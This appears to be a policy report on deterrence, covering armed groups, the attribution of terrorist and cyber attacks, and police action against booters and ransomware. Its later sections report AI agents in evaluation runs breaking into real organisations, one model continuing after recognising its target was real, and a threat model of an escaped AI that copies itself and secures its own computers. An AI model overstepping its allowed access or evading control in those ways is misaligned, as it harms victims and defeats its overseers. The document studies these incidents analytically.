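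Hizballah began firing at Israeli positions on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas attacked Israel. For eleven months it aimed mostly at targets near the border, which suggests that it wanted to avoid a full war, but the threat of one had not kept it out of the fighting. In September 2024 Israel killed Nasrallah and much of the group's leadership, and soon afterwards invaded southern Lebanon. Hizballah accepted a ceasefire that November without getting the truce in Gaza that it had demanded. By then it had lost many of its commanders and weapons, so its restraint in the following months could easily reflect weakness.

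### Hamas before and after 7 October 2023

Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007. By 2023 it collected taxes and benefited from Qatari aid, and thousands of Gazans had permits to work in Israel. Israel had answered attacks with air strikes and closures many times, and threatened to do so again. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023*, counts earlier failures to deter Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021.

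Between these wars, however, the policy seemed to be working. Kirchofer wrote in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial* (2017) that Israel had been relatively successful at managing such groups, partly by forcing those it could hit to restrain others that it couldn't. Hamas stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. About a week before the attack, Israel's national security adviser described Hamas as very restrained.

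On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli troops later found minutes of Hamas leadership meetings in Gaza. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that, according to the minutes, Hamas had avoided major clashes since 2021 so that Israel would think it wanted calm. Hamas's restraint, which officials had attributed to deterrence, was at least partly preparation for the attack.

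Lieberman blames what he calls an attrition trap. A state with strong defences can answer each attack with only limited punishment, and the conflict becomes a test of endurance that the weaker side can win by surviving. He argues that such a state should use ground forces instead of more limited punishment. The trap explains why four earlier wars failed to stop Hamas, but it doesn't show whether the threat of a ground invasion would have deterred the group. Hamas's leaders must have expected a very large response to an attack on this scale, even if they underestimated how long the war would last.

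After Hamas attacked in October 2023, Israel set out to destroy the group, which left little further punishment to threaten. Israel invaded Gaza and killed most of Hamas's senior leaders, and Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths by October 2025. That month Hamas accepted a ceasefire and released the last living hostages in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, but it did not agree to disarm. By then Hamas had lost much of its fighting force, Israel held about half of Gaza, and Qatar, Egypt and Turkey were pressing Hamas to accept. Military pressure probably contributed to the deal, but this was compellence, the use of force to make an opponent act, combined with a reward, and it came only after Israel had failed to deter the attack.

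### The Houthis under air strikes

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control Yemen's capital and the areas where most of its people live. In November 2023 they began attacking ships in the Red Sea and demanded an end to Israel's war in Gaza. On 3 January 2024, the United States and about a dozen allies warned that the Houthis would bear the consequences if they continued. American and British air strikes began the following week. The Houthis kept attacking and sank two merchant ships in the first half of the year.

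The Houthis had ports, fuel depots, power stations and an airport to lose, and American and Israeli aircraft eventually bombed all of these. But they had already survived about seven years of bombing by a coalition led by Saudi Arabia. Confronting Israel and the United States also probably won them admirers at home and abroad, and retaliation would win them more.

The clearest sign that the Houthis responded to retaliation came in 2025. In March the United States began a much heavier campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in less than eight weeks. On 6 May Oman announced a truce between the United States and the Houthis. President Trump said that the Houthis had capitulated, but they had given up little. They had hit no merchant ships that year, although just before the campaign began they had threatened to resume attacks on Israeli shipping. After the truce, they continued to fire missiles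 at Israel, which it did not cover, and in July they sank two more merchant ships. Their attacks on Israel continued even after an Israeli strike in August killed their prime minister and several other ministers.

Events in Gaza explain the timing of the Houthis' pauses better than the air strikes against them do. The Houthis largely held their fire during the Gaza truce that began in January 2025, and again after the ceasefire that October. The strikes may have destroyed launchers and made attacks less frequent. The May truce suggests that the Houthis would spare particular targets in return for an end to the bombing, but not that air strikes made them abandon their wider campaign. The MILF in the Philippines made a similarly limited concession when it gave up particular allies.

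### Whether governing territory makes a difference

All three movements had territory to lose, and all three held back from some attacks they could have carried out. But this does not show that having territory is why they held back, because the cases include no clandestine group facing the same threats, and the studies of the IRA and of Palestinian suicide attackers covered other punishments and other kinds of attack.

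Territory also gives a group room to train fighters and store weapons, so the group can do more damage if it stops holding back. A defender could therefore face fewer attacks from such a group and still suffer more harm. By Benmelech and colleagues' count, suicide attackers killed 515 people in about five years of the second Palestinian uprising. Hamas and its allies, operating from territory that Hamas governed, killed more than twice as many in one day.

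START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* describes better evidence that motives matter, from a study of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. Measures such as metal detectors and police at airport checkpoints made hijackings by people without terrorist aims less likely, but had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. Many of the non-terrorist hijackers presumably wanted money or a way to leave the country, and a high chance of arrest would have defeated both purposes.

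Researchers could test whether territory matters to deterrence by following the same group before and after it gains or loses territory, while its opponent makes similar threats. They would need records of all the threats, including those the government never had to carry out, because a list of strikes leaves out the cases in which deterrence worked. They would also need estimates of the group's weapons and trained fighters, to tell whether a group that held back was unwilling or unable to attack. Captured documents could show whether the leaders considered an attack and rejected it for fear of the response.

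## How often attackers are identified, and what AI changes

In most of the conflicts just described, the government knew which organisation it was fighting. But many terrorists try to hide their part in an attack. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) reports that more than half of terrorist attacks have no credible claim of responsibility. Some groups stay silent, and others claim attacks they did not carry out or try to frame a rival.

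If the purpose of terrorism is to send a message, it seems odd for a group not to claim an attack. Abrahms and Conrad (2017), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, found that groups claim attacks on military targets more readily than attacks on civilians. They argue that killing civilians reduces support for a group, so its leaders distance themselves from such attacks. This suggests that leaders fear public anger, although this fear did not prevent these attacks.

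Investigators can often trace an attack that nobody claims. Osama bin Laden denied responsibility for the September 11 attacks within days and did not openly admit it until 2004, but the United States began bombing Afghanistan less than four weeks after the attacks. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) examined a decade of records and found that the authorities identified the group behind 97% of attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. They argue that a government that gave a terrorist group a nuclear weapon could not expect to remain anonymous. Few governments sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors, so anyone who identified the group would soon suspect the right government, even without tracing the nuclear material.

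Governments can still blame the wrong group at first. On the day of the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, which killed more than 190 people, the Spanish government blamed the Basque group ETA, and the UN Security Council passed a resolution naming ETA as the culprit. Within days the police had arrested suspects from an Islamist cell. A count made years later would include Madrid among the solved cases, but retaliation on the first day would have hit the wrong group.

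Skilled individuals are also harder to find than organisations. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, too few for the attack to count towards the 97%. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist. In 2008 it named another as the attacker, but he had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

### From machine to operator to sponsor

After a cyberattack, investigators first trace the machines it came through, then look for the people operating them, and finally ask whether a government ordered, paid for or tolerated the attack. The nearest machine is usually one that the intruder has hijacked or rented, so investigators may need records from a chain of computers in several countries. Banks writes in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to trace the machines,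 but that identifying the people, organisations or governments responsible remains hard.

Investigators look for habits and mistakes that link a machine to its operator. Operators reuse code and email addresses, work regular office hours, and occasionally forget to switch on the software that hides their location. But even the operator's name may not reveal who gave the order. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that some criminal groups include state hackers working on the side.

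Suppose investigators are 95% sure they have found the right machines, 80% sure which hackers used them if the machines are right, and 60% sure which government sponsored the hackers if the hackers are right. They can then be 76% sure of the hackers (0.95 × 0.8) but only about 46% sure of the government (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6). A defender that insists on 75% certainty, like the one in the model by Baliga and colleagues, could punish the hackers but not the government. But investigators do not always work in this order. An informant inside an intelligence agency may reveal the government's role before anyone has traced the machines.

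In *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil (2016) warns that investigators who rely on technical clues and motive may blame innocent governments, because so many governments have a motive. Canfil suggests asking in advance which governments would benefit from using outside hackers. A government can hide best behind skilled hackers who already share its aims, because it only has to refrain from prosecuting them. Unskilled hackers need training and equipment, and unsympathetic ones need bribes or threats, all of which create evidence of the government's involvement. If the target is well defended, outside hackers may need so much help that the government would do better to carry out the attack itself. Canfil concludes that governments have good reason to use outside hackers less often than people assume.

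AI could weaken this argument. If an AI agent supplies the skill, a government can rely on enthusiasts it would once have had to train, and investigators will find less evidence of the government's help.

### Being sure and persuading others

A government may be sure who attacked it and still struggle to convince others. The United States blamed North Korea within four weeks of the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, but several security experts publicly doubted that North Korea was responsible. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. Officials probably could not have revealed this at the time without losing their access. They set out a detailed public case only in 2018, when prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer.

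A defender can sometimes deter attackers without public proof. The attacker knows that it is guilty, so it has reason to fear a defender that is privately certain of its guilt. But the defender may need proof to persuade allies to join sanctions or to convict someone in court. Proof also reassures innocent governments that they will not be punished for attacks they did not commit.

According to Banks, international law does not require a government to publish its evidence when it accuses another of an attack, and failing to prove the accusation does not itself break the law. A victim may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, to make the attacker stop. But if it acts quickly and targets the wrong government, it has broken the law, even if the mistake was reasonable. Waiting until it is certain carries a different risk, because the response may then look like punishment for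 a past attack, which the law on countermeasures forbids. Protests and economic sanctions carry less legal risk, but Banks thinks they are unlikely to deter further attacks.

### Whether identification improves with the stakes

Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) argues that identification is a matter of degree and depends partly on the skill, time and political effort a government puts in. This is a reply to sceptics, who conclude that threats of punishment can do little against hackers. Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) argues that governments will put in more when the target is valuable, and that ambitious attacks are riskier for the attacker. Lindsay uses a formal model to explain why there are many anonymous attacks on low-value targets and few on high-value ones.

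There are too many attacks to investigate them all. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024. Most of these will go untraced however good the investigators are, so the share that goes untraced is little evidence of what investigators could do after a serious attack.

Large operations also give the attacker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step of a break-in has a 1% chance of leaving a clue that identifies the attacker. A break-in with 10 steps then has about a 10% chance of leaving at least one such clue, and one with 200 steps has about an 87% chance.

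Attackers may go unidentified even when the stakes are high. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Other hackers used some of them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which did billions of dollars of damage around the world. The American government had strong reasons to find the thieves, but years later it had still not publicly named them.

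It is also hard to say how often investigators identify cyberattackers, because victims do not notice every attack and so no complete list exists. Lieber and Press could start from a list of deadly attacks because a bombing is difficult to miss. If the theft of an AI model went unnoticed, the thief would remain anonymous and Lindsay's argument would not apply.

### A Chinese contractor and an unidentified model

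On 26 August 2026, the United States announced that it had seized internet domains used by a Chinese hacking group called QTFY. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint notice from American police, intelligence and military agencies, linked the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. The group looked for weaknesses in the Department of Energy's network in May 2018, took data from more than 300 organisations around the world in May 2024, and looked for weaknesses in an American election system in June 2026.

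QTFY routed its traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial services, so the last machine in the chain could be almost anywhere. But it used its own initials in its domains and in a Gmail address that was receiving complaints about its attacks by November 2019. The agencies also found distinctive user-agent strings, the labels software uses to identify itself to websites, in traffic from several parts of China. They concluded that both QTFY's staff and Chinese government employees had used the relay network.

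This evidence connects the operator to a sponsor, and the company did business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. But QTFY's members also bought and sold access to victims' networks through freelance brokers, so investigators who trace a break-in to QTFY may still not know which customer, if any, wanted it.

More than eight years passed between the first attack on the agencies' list and the seizures. Governments may have identified the group sooner and watched it quietly before exposing it. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes two earlier Chinese networks that operated, one for at least 22 months and the other for more than four years, before the United States disrupted them. An attacker that expects years of useful access before any penalty has less to fear from being identified, whatever the reason for the delay.

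Criminals within reach of a friendly police force may be caught sooner. Uren also reports that Australian police arrested two suspected members of the hacking group TeamPCP in the same year as the attacks they are accused of.

In early July 2026, someone used up to eight AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. Over four days, according to Lee, the agents mapped 21 systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not tell which AI model the agents ran on. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but did not say who was responsible.

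Investigators can identify an attacker without knowing which AI model was used, but knowing the model can help, mainly because its supplier may have records. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep users' instructions and account details. Such records gave Anthropic a view of the attackers in November 2025, when it accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude models against about 30 organisations. Attackers can avoid creating these records by downloading an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and running it on their own computers. Lee also says that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal use of their models.

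Using an open model does not always hide the attacker. Lee cites a finding by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. To make this comparison, TeamT5 must have had some way of recognising the groups after they began using AI.

### How the victims of escaped agents learned who was responsible

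The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without learning who was behind it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safeguards on the leading commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described how the AI agents had got in and what they had taken, but the company did not know which model had powered them. It went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

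OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

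The server's name therefore pointed Hugging Face to the right machine, but by itself it could also have meant that hackers had taken over an OpenAI computer to hide their location. If someone had accused OpenAI on 17 July, the company would probably have denied it in good faith.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, one of them a security company. The earliest break-in dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found that its search had left out some transcripts, and it then discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It went on to search 481 million transcripts and found no more break-ins,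 according to Infosecurity Magazine.

None of the victims in these five cases seems to have worked out by itself whose AI had attacked it. The developers found out from records of what their agents had done, and then told the victims. A hostile government or criminal gang might have similar records but would not volunteer them. But a victim with more time to investigate might have found the answer without help. OpenAI, for example, came forward only about a week after the Hugging Face break-in.

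### Habits that AI hides and reveals

AI agents can hide the habits that investigators use to recognise hackers. If several groups use the same agent, it may write similar code and work in a similar order for all of them. Balassone and colleagues found that agents can also copy the habits of a particular group. In one of the incidents that Anthropic describes, the model opened an email account and used it to register with a public software library, so an investigator could not have found a person who had opened either account.

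But AI-written code would not have removed the clues that QTFY left in its domain names, email address and network traffic. To avoid leaving such clues, a group would have to let AI agents manage its accounts and servers too, and the agents would have to be careful.

The effect also depends on how many steps the agents take. In the earlier example, a human team had a 1% chance of leaving an identifying clue at each of 200 steps, and so an 87% chance of leaving at least one. An agent with a 0.01% chance at each step would have only a 2% chance over 200 steps, but an 82% chance over 17,000, which is roughly the number of events that Hugging Face analysed. These figures assume that the risk at each step is independent. The chance would be lower if the agent always avoided a certain mistake, and higher if it made the same mistake every time.

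AI also helps investigators connect anonymous work to its author. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam et al., 2015) describes a program trained on features such as the layout and structure of people's code. It picked the right author out of 1,600 candidates 94% of the time. The code came from a programming competition whose contestants had no reason to disguise their style, so the method would probably do worse against hackers who disguised theirs.

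Language models can also help identify people from their ordinary writing. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used them to match pseudonymous online profiles with other profiles of the same people. The models found up to 68% of the true matches, and about 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. At that level of accuracy, the best older method found almost none. Much of the information came from details people had mentioned about their lives, which can identify them even if they change their writing style. Because about one proposed match in ten is wrong, the method is acceptable for producing leads, but a match alone would be a poor basis for punishing someone.

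These methods work only if investigators have earlier writing or code by the suspect. Hackers can now ask an AI to rewrite their messages, but many have left years of posts in their own words that investigators can still use. The methods should therefore work best on criminals and freelancers who talk online. They are less likely to identify a disciplined military unit or the official who gave it an order.

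*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warns that it could become impossible to identify some attackers with confidence. Satellites can detect where a nuclear missile came from, but AI might help people create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as a biological agent that takes a long time to cause symptoms. By the time people fell ill, witnesses might have forgotten what they saw and camera recordings might be gone. Attackers could also use AI to produce disinformation to confuse the investigation. Such weapons may never exist, but Lieber and Press's 97% is weak evidence that their users would be identified, because it comes from attacks that investigators noticed at once.

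### Whether threats could reach an uncontrolled AI

Generous and colleagues also consider a powerful AI that has escaped human control and doubt that anyone could deter it, even if everyone knew it was responsible. It might not change its behaviour to avoid punishment. If it could copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might have little effect on it.

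However, they are describing an AI that acts to preserve itself, so it has something to lose. Defenders would be unable to reach most of its copies, though. If it ran on 1,000 computers and defenders could find only 10, they could destroy 1% of its copies. Defenders might instead threaten whatever goal it was pursuing, as Trager and Zagorcheva suggest for armed groups whose members are hard to find, but they would first have to know what the goal was.

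Most governments would presumably also try to shut down a dangerous escaped AI no matter how it behaved. Like an armed group that a government has vowed to destroy, it would then have little reason to hold back.

The break-ins of 2026 do not settle the question, because the agents were trying to complete tests that people had given them. In one of the incidents that Anthropic describes, an older model recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but this did not make it stop. In another, a newer model stopped its attack when it reached the same conclusion. Nobody had threatened either model, so the difference is not evidence about deterrence. It may reflect better training, although Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

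For an AI that nobody controls, Generous and colleagues recommend close monitoring and response teams prepared in advance. They also want defenders to disclose less about how they detect malicious behaviour, because developers currently train AI systems on public discussions of those methods.

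## What arrests, takedowns and sanctions have done to cybercrime

Human hackers can go to prison, unlike escaped AI agents. Criminal hackers work for themselves, often hide their identity and often live abroad, so their response to police action is the closest evidence of how non-state attackers of AI laboratories would respond to threats.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

In the basic condition for deterrence, *s* × *G* < *q* × *C*, doubling the chance of punishment strengthens a threat as much as doubling the punishment. But in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

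Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of prison. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes once they turned 18, although adult courts punish more heavily. In another study, young men thought their risk of going to jail for car theft rose by about five percentage points when they became adults, but they showed no convincing sign of changing their behaviour. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. The law reduced arrests among them by about 20%, but it probably cost more than the crimes it prevented would have. The threat of prison worked most clearly in a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. Many of them paid when they faced imminent and nearly certain jail time, even if it was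 short.

Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence deters few additional people. Arrest itself also harms the person arrested, because friends, family and employers hear about it.

Anonymity makes punishment less certain, and it also spares unidentified offenders public disgrace. Suppose a hacker has a 20% chance of being identified, a 25% chance of being arrested if identified, and an 80% chance of being convicted if arrested. The hacker's chance of going to prison is then 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 4%. A government can double the sentence by passing a law, but that alone would not change the hacker's 96% chance of avoiding prison.

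### Police action against attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many buyers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied how police action affected these attacks in *Booting the Booters*. They used the running attack totals that booters publish to attract customers, and five years of records from decoy servers that attackers had tried to exploit.

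The study modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and for the time of year, since attacks rise in the school holidays. Attacks fell significantly below the expected level in five periods, each beginning around the time of a widely known event.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---:|---:|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
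| A British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| American courts sentence the creators of the Mirai attack software, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI arrests three booter operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The action with the longest-lasting effect took almost no police effort. HackForums closed its booter section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent, and customers then found it harder to find a working booter or compare how well booters worked. The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, but attacks began to grow again in March 2019, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name.

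The court cases had no consistent effect. The operator of another booter received a two-year sentence in April 2017, and no significant fall followed. The Mirai sentences came before the largest fall in the table, although none of the three men went to prison. Collier and colleagues looked for falls first and then for events that might explain them, which makes chance matches more likely. The eight weeks after the Mirai case end exactly when the FBI's December operation begins, so it is hard to say how long either effect would have lasted alone.

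Differences between countries are better evidence that the police caused some of the falls in attacks. After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, but did not clearly change in Russia, which rarely extradites suspects. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge because the Dutch police had led the operation.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also tried warnings. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it paid for advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. In 2017, attacks on Britain had been growing at about 60% of the American rate. During the campaign they stopped growing, while American growth sped up. Attacks on Britain began to rise again within a few months of the last advertisement.

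Collier and colleagues doubt that this was classical deterrence. They think the advertisements worked by contradicting a widespread belief among young users that booting was harmless and practically legal. The advertisements may also have made users who thought there was no penalty start to fear one, and the study's data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, such advertisements would do little to stop people who already know they are committing a serious crime, as anyone stealing an AI model presumably does.

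### A larger operation with a shorter effect

Researchers disagreed about how well the December 2018 operation worked. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic through a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues suggest that this study measured a smaller effect because it did not allow for the usual increase at Christmas.

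In December 2022 the police tried again on a larger scale. The FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation, and American and British police arrested seven people. A second round of seizures followed in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. According to the Cambridge researchers' blog post *Taking Down Booters*, these sites were meant to make customers wonder whether the police were running the next one too. The anonymity that usually protects criminals prevented customers from checking.

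Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used four separate sets of attack records to measure the effects of two rounds of booter takedowns. After the first round, attacks around the world fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks. The second round had no clear effect. Just over half of the booters taken down in the first round came back, typically within a day, as did all 11 in the second, typically within two days. The sites that returned had 80–90% fewer visitors than before, so customers must have gone elsewhere. The fall in attacks after the first round may be partly seasonal, because two of the four sets of records also show a fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

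Fear of the police did grow. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mostly talked about how incompetent the British police were, but now some discussed the risk of arrest. Of the 23 booters that never returned, the operators of two openly gave up, and one operator offered the source code for sale. These operators may well have been deterred, but the two largest booters survived both rounds, and new ones replaced those that had closed.

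Booter customers should have been easy to catch, because only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through common services for hiding a user's location. But the police, who believed that most customers were minors, seldom prosecuted them, so the risk of punishment stayed low even without much anonymity. Professional hackers hide more carefully, but the police also try harder to find them.

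### LockBit and its partners

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, and often copy them, then demand money to unlock the files and keep the copies private. In many gangs, a core group supplies the software and a website, and partners called affiliates carry out the break-ins in return for most of the ransom.

In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and police from several other countries broke into the systems of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. They seized its servers, cryptocurrency accounts and decryption keys, according to CFO Dive. Affiliates who logged in found a police message addressing them by username. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the gang's leader and imposed sanctions on him. He had been so confident of his anonymity that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

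LockBit had a new website within a week, but affiliates had reason to think that working with it would expose them to the police. The NCA counted 69 active affiliates in May, down from 194 before the operation. TechInformed reports that ransom payments to LockBit were 79% lower in the second half of 2024. The gang's reputation among victims also suffered, because the police found data that it had promised to delete. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that some victims won't pay a gang under sanctions because they might be breaking the law. Sanctions can therefore have some effect even on a man in Russia whom no Western court can try.

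Gangs can sometimes evade sanctions by hiding who they are. Evil Corp, a Russian gang that the United States sanctioned in 2019, switched between several brands of ransomware, apparently so that victims would not realise whom they were paying.

A rival gang, BlackCat, destroyed its own reputation in March 2024, when its leaders disappeared with a ransom of about $22 million from an American health-care company without paying the affiliate who had carried out the attack. The FBI had disrupted BlackCat three months earlier, which may have persuaded its leaders to take the money and leave.

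Many of the affiliates seem to have joined other gangs rather than quit ransomware. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, the number of active gangs rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, and the ten largest gangs' share of known victims fell from 68% to 57%. By early 2026 that share had risen to 71%. Check Point Research describes this as a recurring pattern in which affiliates scatter after a police operation and the surviving gangs recruit them. The operation therefore deterred people from working with LockBit much more than from taking part in ransomware.

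### Ransom payments and their causes

Most estimates of ransom payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. It revises its totals as it discovers more payments. The table combines figures from Chainalysis reports, as cited in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story*, The Record and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate | Victims who paid |
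|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $567 million | – | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | about $1.25 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 64% |
| 2025 | $820 million | expected to reach $900 million | 28% |

Ransomware payments fell sharply in 2024 and then stayed about level. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* reports an 8% fall in 2025, but it compares the first estimate for 2025 with a revised estimate for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost the same. TRM Labs, another company that traces ransomware payments, also found that they were steady in 2025, at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

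Payments could have fallen for three reasons. Police may have left gangs unable to attack (disruption), criminals may have held back for fear of punishment (deterrence), or victims may have refused to pay. Refusing to pay lowers *G* for every gang, including gangs that no one can identify.

Disruption explains part of the fall in 2024, since LockBit and BlackCat both collapsed that year. The best sign that gangs were afraid is that many left large sums in their cryptocurrency wallets. According to TechTarget, Chainalysis thought they feared police action against the services that launder ransoms. This fear makes a ransom less useful to a gang, but it may not stop the gang from attacking again.

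Ransomware payments did not rise in 2025, and the main reason seems to be that more victims refused to pay. Chainalysis found that gangs claimed 50% more attacks that year than the year before, while the share of victims who paid fell by more than half. The share who pay is uncertain, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands* cites a survey from January 2025 in which 51% of victims had paid, and a consulting firm whose clients paid after only about 30% of negotiations.

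It is also unclear how much attacks have increased. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims in the first half of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, but it relies on gangs' websites, which mainly list victims who have not paid. If gangs attacked 1,000 organisations a year and the share that paid fell from 64% to 28%, the number left to list would double from 360 to 720 without any increase in attacks. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that attacks have become rarer, as they should have if arrests and sanctions had deterred many gangs.

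Refusing to pay ransoms would also do little to stop the theft of an AI model, because a thief who wants to use the model already has it, whether or not the laboratory pays.

### Whether threats kept serious attacks rare before AI

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, take a more favourable view of deterrence. They point out that many companies have poor security but have never suffered a serious attack. They think the threat of prosecution deterred more attacks than one would expect from the profits alone, for three reasons. Investigators could often recognise hackers by their habits. Extradition treaties meant that living abroad did not fully protect hackers, and in 2025 Italian police, at the request of the United States, arrested an alleged Chinese hacker who was travelling in Italy. Governments that tolerated hackers also pressed them to avoid attacks that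 would cause an international crisis.

The May 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States, illustrates the third reason. The Russian government was reportedly displeased with DarkSide, the gang responsible, which announced within days that it was closing. But a very similar gang called BlackMatter appeared about two months later. Such pressure may have made gangs more careful about their targets, but they still collected a record amount in ransoms in 2023.

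Murphy and Stone also offer an explanation based on labour rather than punishment. Break-ins required skilled people, who were scarce, and many of them could earn a good living in legal software jobs. If labour was the main limit, attacks would increase as AI replaced it, even if the risk of prison stayed the same. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning $100,000, an expected return of $5,000 before any punishment. A gang would not attack if the work cost $8,000. If AI reduced that cost to $1,000, the gang would expect to gain $4,000, and an expected punishment equivalent to, say, $500 would not deter it.

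They expect AI to weaken the threat of punishment as well, by removing some of the habits that identify hackers and by enabling more people to attack. They think it very unlikely that so many attackers would all hold back to avoid provoking a powerful government.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026

The first signs of such a change were faint. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026 but mostly added to established methods. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented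 rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attackers exploiting more flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software made for testing defences with cheap open models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

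The NCSC's account fits the explanation based on costs. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and had gained no new abilities, but could work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it likewise expects AI to change the scale and efficiency of attacks but not what attackers want.

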